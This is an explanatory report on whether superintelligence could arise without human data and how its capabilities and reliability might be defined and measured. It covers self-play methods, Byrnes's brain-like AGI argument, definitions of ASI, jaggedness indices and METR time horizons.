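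Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation. Three of the six "cofounders" worked with Silver on AlphaStar. The company also needs a lot of computation. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, reports that it will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips through Google.

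It doesn't appear to have published any results yet. Sequoia Capital writes that Silver "is proving" that agents can develop non-human strategies for unsolved problems, but Sequoia is an investor, and Silver's published successes so far come from games and mathematics.

Sutton has co-founded a different company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. They also want agents to learn continuously from their own experience, but Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that they consider synthetic data "a big mistake". Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. If they are right, a superintelligence could learn only part of what it needs from a simulator, and would have to learn the rest at the speed of real events.

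### Karpathy's comparison with evolution

Sutton often points to animals, which learn without reading anything. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, replied in October 2025 that animals don't start from scratch. A zebra can stand and run very soon after birth, long before it could have learned to by trial and error, because evolution prepared its brain over hundreds of millions of years. Karpathy called pretraining "our crappy evolution": developers can't repeat that process, so they use human text to give a network a useful starting point and then apply RL.

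The comparison explains well why RL on a random network makes no progress in language, but evolution and pretraining provide different things. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each holding up to two bits, for a total of about 6.2 billion bits (less than 800 megabytes). An adult brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections, so the genome has less than one bit for every 10,000 of them. Evolution therefore can't have set most connections individually. It must have mainly supplied a way of learning, with some rough wiring and drives such as hunger and curiosity, whereas pretraining fills a network's parameters with facts and skills.

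Karpathy accepts this difference, and has suggested that models might even do better if they remembered less. His reply is strong evidence that a learner needs some kind of preparation before it can benefit from experience, but much weaker evidence that the preparation must come from human text.

### What "zero data" means for language models

*Absolute Zero* (2025), by Zhao and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to bring self-play to language models. One model both invents programming problems and solves them. It may have to predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. A Python interpreter checks the answers. If the model solves a problem in a share s of its attempts, the reward for inventing that problem is

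r = 1 − s if s > 0, and r = 0 if s = 0

A problem that the model solves a quarter of the time earns a reward of 0.75. Impossible problems and ones that it always solves earn nothing, so the model learns to invent problems that it can only sometimes solve.

However, the method starts with a pretrained model. Zhao and colleagues mostly used versions of Qwen2.5, which its developer had pretrained on up to 18 trillion tokens. "Zero data" means that people supplied no problems or answers for the RL stage. Larger models gained more, with average scores on mathematics and programming tests rising by 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. R-Zero, a similar method from the same year, also starts with a pretrained model.

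Yang and colleagues, in their survey of such methods, describe a ladder from human judgment of every answer up to an idealised system that creates its own tasks, environments and rewards. They note that a system high on the ladder may still have got its goals, initial data or tools from people. They also warn of "curriculum collapse", which can happen when a system's self-made tasks stop being varied or useful.

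More recent work does begin with random networks. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), a generator writes short programs in a minimal language. Its instructions change bytes on a tape, repeat steps and output the results. Any string of instructions runs without errors, and the language can in principle express any computation. A second network, the learner, trains on the programs' output. Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it* describes what is probably the same study, by researchers at Tel Aviv University and Stanford. The generator receives feedback on how much its programs help the learner, and some of the programs came to produce the Fibonacci sequence.

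The researchers then tested the learner on real text, images, sounds, music, code and DNA. Its predictions improved steadily in many of these areas as they used more computation for training, although its training had included no such data. This is fairly strong evidence that some general skill at finding patterns doesn't depend on human data. The models were small, though, and the researchers stress that practice with random programs can't teach facts about the world, such as what year a treaty was signed or which drugs interact.

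For now, such methods will most likely be used to prepare networks for ordinary pretraining. In the same study, a network prepared this way learned faster from real data. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) also aims to prepare networks for later training, using programs that generate synthetic data. A language model guides the search for good programs, so the method still depends indirectly on human text.

### Byrnes's argument from the brain

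In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that superintelligence will come from "brain-like AGI", a kind of learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet and that doesn't learn by imitating human text.

He considers the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random and has about 100 million repeating units. He thinks it explains most of human intelligence. For readers who disagree, he offers a broader premise. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, and it changed fairly little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with brains of this one design invented farming, computers and rockets. Children who grow up without a grammatical language can even create one together, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with a new sign language.

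The broader version is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that the learning algorithm is simple. The genome's hundreds of megabytes could hold a large computer program, even if most of the genome has nothing to do with learning. Karpathy's point about evolution also applies, because the brain's way of learning may depend on many adjustments that would be hard to rediscover.

Byrnes's next premise is that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", which language models lack. He thinks developers compensate for this with huge amounts of computation and engineering. One objection is that someone would have found such a valuable idea by now. Byrnes admits that such late discoveries are rare, but he gives examples such as wheels on suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He adds that an elegant mathematical proof can take generations to find. His strongest reply is that researchers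 have spent decades and billions of dollars on the cortex and still don't know how it works. This shows that there is something left to discover, but it could also mean that the cortex's algorithm is complicated.

### Training on one graphics card

Byrnes guesses that a human-level system running at human speed would need about one gaming graphics card, even to train from scratch. He puts the training computation at a thousandth of what developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²². He expects researchers to use something like ten of Nvidia's H100 chips for a couple of weeks. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, those chips could do 1.2 × 10²² operations in two weeks, fairly close to his figure. A gaming card doing 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about three years to do all 2 × 10²², somewhat longer than the "many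 months" he mentions.

He says he isn't defending this estimate in the post, and refers readers to an earlier essay. The estimate rests on his views about which computations the brain performs, and nobody can test those views properly while the algorithm is unknown.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on Byrnes's post that a new paradigm would also need scale, at least at first. Early versions would use computation perhaps a thousand times less efficiently than the brain, and developers would compensate with large clusters of chips. Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would have used a much bigger cluster to train a system that could automate large parts of AI research. This seems right if rough versions of the algorithm work at all, but it would be wrong if the algorithm didn't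 work until researchers found one last crucial piece.

### Thirty person-years or less

Byrnes's most unusual claim is that once the new kind of system first does something impressive, reaching superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 more person-years of research, and at most about two years of calendar time. He says the same progress takes millions of person-years of research in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence.

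He argues that imitation made language models useful early but limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like system would have to build up to human understanding, as AlphaZero did in chess and Go. It would impress nobody until it could do things that language models can't, and by then it would already be close to superintelligence. Developers could then add neurons, run it faster and combine what many copies had learned. He can't think of any obstacle that would still take hundreds of person-years to overcome once the system had produced impressive results. In July 2026 he added that the long series of efficiency gains in language models comes from their particular dependence on data and computation, and wouldn't apply to brain-like AGI.

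Greenblatt disagrees, partly because a simple idea can take a long time to develop. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but they took years of work. He also expects developers to combine a new algorithm with imitation, which would make the algorithm useful earlier and its progress more gradual. Byrnes replied that people don't learn by automatically repeating what they hear, and that such a habit would hinder them. That may be true of people, but developers could use human data in other ways, such as training the system to predict what an expert would do.

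Greenblatt also reads the history of Go differently. One AlphaGo Zero run went from about the level of the world's 1,000th-best player to above the best in roughly 25 hours, which seems to support Byrnes. Measured in standard deviations of human skill, Greenblatt puts a skilled player 2 above the median and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 above it. From AlphaGo Zero's gains of 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase in computation, he estimates that crossing this gap takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. For AI systems that match top human experts, he expects only about 1.2 per tenfold increase. If that lower rate held across the whole gap, the factor would be

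10^(5.5/1.2) ≈ 38,000

A developer that started with a gaming card might cover that increase quickly by moving to a data centre, but one that already needed a data centre could not. The estimate of 30 person-years therefore depends heavily on the undefended estimate of computation.

### Will language models get there first?

Even if Byrnes is right about the brain, language models may become superintelligent before anyone finds its algorithm. He roughly estimates that the new paradigm will take 5 to 25 years to arrive. Transformer makes a similar point about the alternatives in general. Byrnes replies that language models will never scale to superintelligence, whatever training or software developers add, but he says he won't argue for this in the post. That is a strong claim to leave undefended, because his conclusion about which kind of system comes first depends on it.

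Another possibility is that language models will discover the new algorithm. Byrnes expects them to be useful research tools, much like existing programming software, but not independent researchers. He wrote that in mid-2025. Anthropic and OpenAI now attribute a large share of AI research to their models, which makes his view less convincing, though the companies' figures are self-reported. Byrnes adds that he mostly cares about what happens after the discovery, whoever makes it.

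For a system to learn without a large stock of human data, only the first part of Byrnes's argument has to be true, that the brain's way of learning exists and someone can find it. His estimates of computation and research time affect how suddenly such a system would arrive and how many groups could build it. The system could still read human writing. Byrnes imagines it spending a day reading about an unfamiliar subject and coming to understand it more deeply than any expert does. The most plausible version of this route is a superintelligence that doesn't need human text to become intelligent but still uses it to find out what people know.

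### Whole brain emulation

Another way to use the brain would be to copy it without understanding its algorithm. In whole brain emulation, researchers would scan a brain in enough detail to simulate its neurons and connections on a computer. The copy would keep what the person had learned, so it wouldn't need pretraining.

Researchers are a long way from emulating a human brain. In 2024 they published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and a simple simulation based on it correctly predicted which neurons control some feeding and grooming behaviour. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with some 500 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's, and a wiring diagram alone doesn't show how connections change as the brain learns.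 A human emulation would start with one person's abilities, so developers would have to speed it up, improve it or run many copies together before it came close to superintelligence.

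## How exactly can its capabilities be stated in advance?

Suppose a laboratory emulated the brain of an excellent physicist and ran 10,000 copies of it. Whether the copies together would be a superintelligence depends on whom we compare them with and on how many kinds of task we compare them, so a forecast about superintelligence can't be more exact than the definition it uses.

### Three definitions

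In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. The definition doesn't specify how the intellect works, so it can apply to an emulated brain or a language model. But it gives forecasters little to check, because it doesn't say how large a lead counts as "much smarter" or how many fields the system may fail in. It can only rule out clear failures, such as 10,000 copies of one physicist, who would be no better than the original at writing novels.

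Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, make the comparison easier to measure by dividing performance into levels:

| Level | Performance | Example in a narrow field |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
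| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue |
| 5. Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

A general system is rated at a given level only if it performs at that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A general system at level 5 is an ASI. Morris and colleagues put the chatbots of 2023 at level 1, because they could write short essays competently but were weak at mathematics and at getting facts right.

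Researchers can check a system's percentile on a single task by testing people on it. But Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks, and they hesitate to say what share of them a system has to pass, though they expect it to be very high but below 100%. It is therefore easier to show that a system hasn't reached a level than to show that it has, because finding things that people can typically do and it can't is evidence against it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also criticize the scheme for treating every system as either narrow or general, and propose five degrees of generality instead.

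Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar. Their ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it would need perhaps a tenth of the time. The 2010 limit stops the experts from winning by first building an ASI and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues also considered defining ASI as a system to which a large group of people could add nothing, but rejected this, partly because it might set the bar even higher.

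Nobody can run their test as described. A forecaster could instead look at what large research fields achieved between 2010 and 2020, but the training data of a system trained on later text would already include the results.

### How one system can pass and fail

A system might beat every person at nearly every desk job, and its owner might be able to run 1,000 copies of it at 20 times human speed. It would reach level 5, and it would meet Bostrom's definition if its lead over people were large enough. In Genewein and colleagues' test, a group of 20,000 experts would do 200,000 person-years of work in ten years. The system would have one year, in which its copies would do 20,000 years of work. Even if the work divided up perfectly, the system would fail unless each of those 20,000 years was worth more than ten years of an expert's work.

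Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people a system is compared with may use tools, including AI tools. A system might outperform any number of experts using 2010 software and still lose to one person using the best AI available at the time. It can hardly ever outperform a person who is allowed to use the system itself.

Whether a system counts as an ASI can also depend on physical skills. A system that can't cook in an unfamiliar kitchen or perform surgery could still be an ASI under Morris and colleagues' definition, which doesn't require physical skills. It might fail Bostrom's test of "practically every field", depending on whether cooking and surgery count as fields of intellect.

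### The Legg–Hutter measure

All these definitions compare the system with people, whose abilities change as their tools improve. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that doesn't, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π,μ), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that produces observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions. It could be a game of chess.
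- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π,μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

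Every extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Suppose one agent earns 0.5 in an environment with a complexity of 10 bits, another earns a full 1 in an environment of 20 bits, and both earn nothing elsewhere. The agent in the simpler environment scores 512 times as high. Deep Blue also scores very low, because chess is fairly complex and Deep Blue can't do anything else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

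The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10, although a longer formula fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to this use of the razor. The objection matters because different weights could rank the same agents differently.

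### AIXI, the ideal agent

AIXI, an imaginary agent that Hutter defined, has the highest possible score. It begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world, and gives simpler ones a higher probability. After each observation it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, so hypotheses that predicted the observation well become more probable. Before each action it considers every possible future under every remaining hypothesis, and picks the action with the highest expected long-run reward. It explores when the information is likely to bring more reward than it gives up by exploring, and otherwise uses what it knows.

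AIXI is best on average, but it doesn't always succeed. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner gives the player a $10 note each time the player says "yes", but on the 13th round shoots any player who says it. An intelligent player has no way to foresee this, and so does worse than a player who wasn't intelligent enough to notice that saying "yes" earned money.

AIXI shows that there is a limit to how well any agent can learn from a given amount of experience. Even an ideal agent has to gather evidence, so a superintelligence can't be all-knowing. But we can't tell from this limit how close a real system could get to it, or whether a system at some point below it could build a fusion reactor. We also don't know where people are on the scale. Legg and Hutter suggest that a person might not score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms, since so much of the brain is specialised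 for human senses.

Nobody can compute AIXI's actions or any agent's exact score, because Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable. To prove that a program is the shortest that produces a given output, a researcher would have to rule out every shorter program, but some of those run for a very long time and no general method can tell whether they will ever stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore tried to turn the definition into a practical test, which can only sample some of the environments.

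The choice of programming language is another problem. If a different language makes the description of chess 20 bits shorter and leaves the others unchanged, chess counts about a million times as much. Genewein and colleagues accept that this may matter in practice. They also point out that AIXI is a learning method, so the fair comparison is with a way of training models, not a finished model. They use the measure to support the idea that intelligence is a continuum, with ASI well above AGI and no need for an exact line between them, but they don't score anything with it.

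### The same average with different abilities

A single score can hide a missing skill. Imagine two systems with the following scores:

| Domain | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge | 80 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 80 | 100 |
| Programming | 80 | 100 |
| Interpreting images | 80 | 100 |
| Remembering new results | 80 | 0 |
| Average | 80 | 80 |

System A scores 80 on each of five skills, and system B scores 100 on four and 0 on the fifth, so both average 80. A company wants to develop a battery over a year, with each experiment building on earlier ones, and the project needs all five skills. If, for simplicity, we treat each score as the chance that the system can handle that part of the project, and assume that the parts are independent, A has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of succeeding and B always fails. For a project that takes an afternoon and needs only the four skills B has,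 A succeeds 41% of the time and B always succeeds. A forecaster who knew only the averages couldn't tell which system to expect to succeed at either project.

Researchers call a profile like B's "jagged". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a system ahead of people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on the other 20%. People are uneven too, but they can often compensate. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) gives the example of a student who procrastinates, gets a D and then works harder. It suggests that AI systems are jagged partly because they lack this ability to monitor and correct themselves.

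One remedy is to change how the average treats low scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses a generalised mean of the n scores s₁ to sₙ:

M_p = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p)/n)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, which is 80 for system A and 0 for system B. The geometric mean suits the battery project but is much too harsh for the afternoon's work, so no value of p is right for every purpose.

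### The profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5

The best-known profile of real models comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and adapt the tests that psychologists use on people. Ten domains count for up to ten points each:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
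| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Judged by their scores in the ten domains, GPT-5 is much more capable than GPT-4, but its capabilities are no more even. GPT-4 scored zero in four domains and GPT-5 in only one, but the standard deviation across domains rose from about 2.7 points to 3.1, because the strong domains improved a lot and long-term memory storage didn't improve at all.

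The total gives every domain the same weight. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system can earn nine points for speed even if it can't retain anything new, and doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the definition doesn't specify whether a system passes if it shows an ability only when someone prompts it.

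The scale's maximum is also too low for forecasts about superintelligence. A score of 100% means AGI, so a system that only just matched an educated adult in every domain would get the same score as one that far surpassed everybody.

### Has the unevenness shrunk?

There doesn't appear to be a published rescoring of 2026 models on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. Google DeepMind researchers have proposed a direct measure of unevenness, which Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call the jaggedness index. For each task i, they calculate how many standard deviations the model is above or below the human average:

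zᵢ = (xᵢ − mean of human scores) / (standard deviation of human scores)

They cap the z values, for example at 3 and −3, so that one extreme result can't dominate the index J. J is the standard deviation of the capped values, so a model with the same z on every task has J = 0.

Their example uses two tasks, competition mathematics and the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 above average on the mathematics and 1.02 below it on the puzzles, which gives J = 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro was 2.29 and 0.47 above average, which gives J = 0.91. The profile became more even because the weaker skill improved faster. But perfect scores on both tests would still give J = 0.47, because of how people's scores are spread. The researchers present the figures only as an illustration, and two tasks are far too few to describe a general system.

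The cap causes a different problem for superintelligence. If a system were more than three standard deviations above people at everything, all its values would be capped at 3 and J would be 0, indicating perfectly even abilities, even if the system were far better at chemistry than at diplomacy.

Other evidence from 2026 suggests that large gaps remain. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that agents still fail about one attempt in three and that robots struggle in unstructured environments. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) shows that AI outperforms experts on graduate-level science questions but does worse than people at household tasks. It also lists AI's score on ARC-AGI-2 as 4.9%, although a model had already reached 54% by December 2025. A capability profile can therefore be badly out of date within months, particularly in the domains where AI was weakest.

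Capabilities are also uneven within a domain. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that answer one question correctly and a very similar one wrongly, with full confidence both times. An average score for the domain would hide this unevenness too.

Morris and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to stay jagged, but they acknowledge the opposing view that a sufficiently advanced system could teach itself whatever it lacked. That is plausible for skills it can practise and check on a computer, but less so for skills that need slow experience in the physical world. Under any of the definitions above, a superintelligence would have few weaknesses relative to people but could still be much further ahead in some fields than in others.

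### How precise should an assumption be?

The simplest capability assumption is a threshold, such as "better than every individual at 95% of these 200 tasks". Anyone can check it once the tasks and the people are fixed, and it is precise enough to forecast when general ability will reach some level. A system that meets the threshold might still be unable to develop a particular drug, because the necessary skill could be in the remaining 5%.

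A profile with a minimum score in each domain prevents strengths in some domains from hiding weaknesses in others. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a rule of this kind. A system reaches a level only if it passes the threshold in every family of abilities, and its score for a family is its worst result on any of that family's sets of tests. The forecaster still has to choose domains that are relevant to the conclusion. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) notes that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people, so very exact minimums would imply more precision than the tests can support.

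The most precise way to state a system's capabilities in advance is to list tasks and the conditions under which it will do them. One entry might be "Given one ordinary chemistry laboratory, $10 million and a year, the system will design a battery that stores twice as much energy per kilogram as the best one on sale today." The conditions matter because a system might succeed with a thousand laboratories and fail with one.

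But adding tasks makes the whole assumption less likely to be true. If a forecaster gives a system a 90% chance of being able to do each of ten tasks, and these chances are independent, the chance that it can do all ten is only about 35%. It would be closer to 90% if the tasks depended on much the same ability. Forecasters should therefore list only the tasks their conclusion depends on. Someone predicting that AI will take over AI research should specify programming, designing experiments and judging the results, but can leave out surgery.

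## How accurate and reliable would its work be?

A system that can design a better battery might succeed on every attempt or only on a few. One success in three attempts could be enough for a laboratory that tests every design and discards the failures, but it would be disastrous in air traffic control. Forecasters therefore need to state both the difficulty of a task and the success rate at that difficulty.

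### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the horizon is not the time a model can work alone, as people often assume.

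As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each model six times on every task, then fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

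t = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

A model that completes two days of skilled work half the time may be highly reliable only on very short jobs. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at 16 hours or more. Suppose it was exactly 16 hours, or 960 minutes, and the 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, or 186 minutes. If the horizon in minutes at success rate p is 960 × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β), then 186 = 960 × (1/4)^(1/β) and β is about 0.845. This gives a horizon of about 29 minutes at 95% and about 4 minutes at 99%.

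### Why the four minutes is fragile

Small changes in the inputs change a model's estimated time horizon a lot. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts one model's 80% horizon at 4 hours, while its 50% horizon could easily be more than 16 hours.

| 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 95% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 3 h 6 min | 29 min | 4 min |
| 16 hours | 4 h | 51 min | 10 min |
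| 32 hours | 3 h 6 min | 13 min | 50 seconds |

The last row is odd because a model that is better at long tasks comes out much worse at short ones. This happens only because the curve has to pass through both points, which makes it flatter.

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the set has few very long tasks and that the human completion times for them are more often guesses. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

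Reliability on short tasks is also hard to measure. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones would distort the result. If the scoring is wrong on one task in a hundred, a flawless model scores 99%. Even a model that completed all of 228 independent tasks could still have a failure rate of up to about 1.3%, at 95% confidence.

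The logistic curve may also have the wrong shape in the range the example uses. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Both extrapolated figures, 29 minutes and 4 minutes, fall in that range. If a model fails 5% of half-hour tasks, shortening them to four minutes may not lower its failure rate much.

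Errors in the human completion times also affect the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 4-minute horizon could be anywhere from under 2 minutes to about 9. The doubling time barely changed in any version of the analysis, which makes METR's trend more trustworthy than its estimates of the horizons themselves.

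METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend. If horizons at every success rate doubled every four months, the 99% horizon would go from 4 minutes to 16 hours in about two years and seven months. But commenters on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 50% and 80% horizons, which used to move together, have recently diverged. This could be noise, or the models' ability to do long tasks could be improving faster than their reliability.

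### Newer measurements

METR updated its tests in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker where a task needs judgment. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

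Success rates on companies' own work are lower than the benchmark suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated in November 2026 that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. A logistic curve through the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. Naam also estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google. The two OpenAI figures match partly by luck, because the rough curve makes no such adjustment.

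Some of the gap comes from how METR measures the length of a task. Its testers are new to the task, and someone who knows the project might need only a tenth of the time. Length also leaves out much that affects success, such as the kind of work involved. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of those in writing code to serve models.

### How errors compound

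If a job has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any mistake ruins the job, the chance of finishing it correctly is pⁿ. For 100 steps, that is 37% if each step is 99% reliable and about 90% if each is 99.9% reliable. A superintelligence running a research programme might take 10,000 steps. At 99.9% per step, its chance of finishing correctly would be about 1 in 22,000. To finish correctly nine times in ten, it could make only about one error per 95,000 steps.

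This is too simple a model of today's agents. With a constant error rate, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 5 hours 9 minutes, well above either figure for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview must therefore fail at some fairly short tasks much more often than a constant error rate would predict. On the other hand, an agent that notices a mistake can often repair it, which takes time but doesn't ruin the job. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

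### What checking and retrying can do

A system that gets 1% of steps wrong has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. Suppose a check catches 90% of wrong steps and never rejects a right one, and the system redoes every step that fails. The error rate per step then falls to about 0.1%, and the chance of completing all 100 steps without an error rises to 90%. A further check that catches 90% of the remaining errors raises that chance to 99%.

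That last gain requires the checks to miss different errors. If the extra check misses the same errors as the original, the chance stays at 90%. Copies of one model are especially likely to agree on a mistake because they have the same parameters and learned from the same data. For example, if a wrong melting point appears throughout the training text, a thousand copies may confirm it, though measuring the melting point once would reveal the error.

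Retries have the same weakness. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at a mixed task has a 50% chance of success, the overall success rate is also 50%. Ten attempts and a perfect checker would then solve just under 67% of the tasks, compared with 99.9% if every task had a 50% chance. Even a thousand attempts would solve hardly any more than ten, because GPT-5 always fails at about a third of the tasks.

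Retries also help only if the successful attempt can be recognised and the failures do no lasting harm. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own caveats that all its original tasks can be scored automatically and very few punish a single mistake. A programmer can run a failed test again, but a negotiator can't take back an offer and a chemist may have only one sample. A check on a research plan may be no better than the system that wrote the plan. Retries should therefore make a superintelligence far more reliable at programming than at diplomacy, at least until its judgment is very good.

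### Exact results from an approximate network

A network that multiplies 4,817 by 9,236 internally has to produce every digit of 44,489,812 from approximate learned computations. If it writes a line of Python instead, it only has to copy the two numbers and choose the right operation, and the interpreter does the multiplication exactly. This is one reason an approximate network can do precise work, even in much longer calculations. The remaining risk is that the network sets up the calculation incorrectly. If it enters a price in dollars where the program expects cents, the answer will be wrong even though the arithmetic is exact.

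Networks can also write down rules they have worked out themselves. ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra turning unfamiliar games into compact logical rules, with its own shorthand for keeping track of them. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Explicit rules are easier to apply consistently and to test, but they can still be wrong, since the model has to infer them from what it has seen. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the same model has a 50% horizon of very roughly 15 to 40 minutes when it doesn't write out its reasoning. That estimate comes from a different set of tasks, so it isn't comparable with METR's.

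Simulators extend this to physical problems. A program can calculate the stresses in a proposed bridge far more accurately than a network could guess them, and the system can try thousands of designs before anyone builds one. But most simulators are approximate, and their results depend on the data people enter. If the real steel is weaker than the value entered in the program, a bridge that stands in every simulation may still fall when built.

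Proof checkers give the strongest guarantee that a model's work is correct. Genewein and colleagues mention a proposed AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups. The proof is written in Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof also uses. A model could make thousands of bad attempts for each good one and still produce a valid proof, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow.

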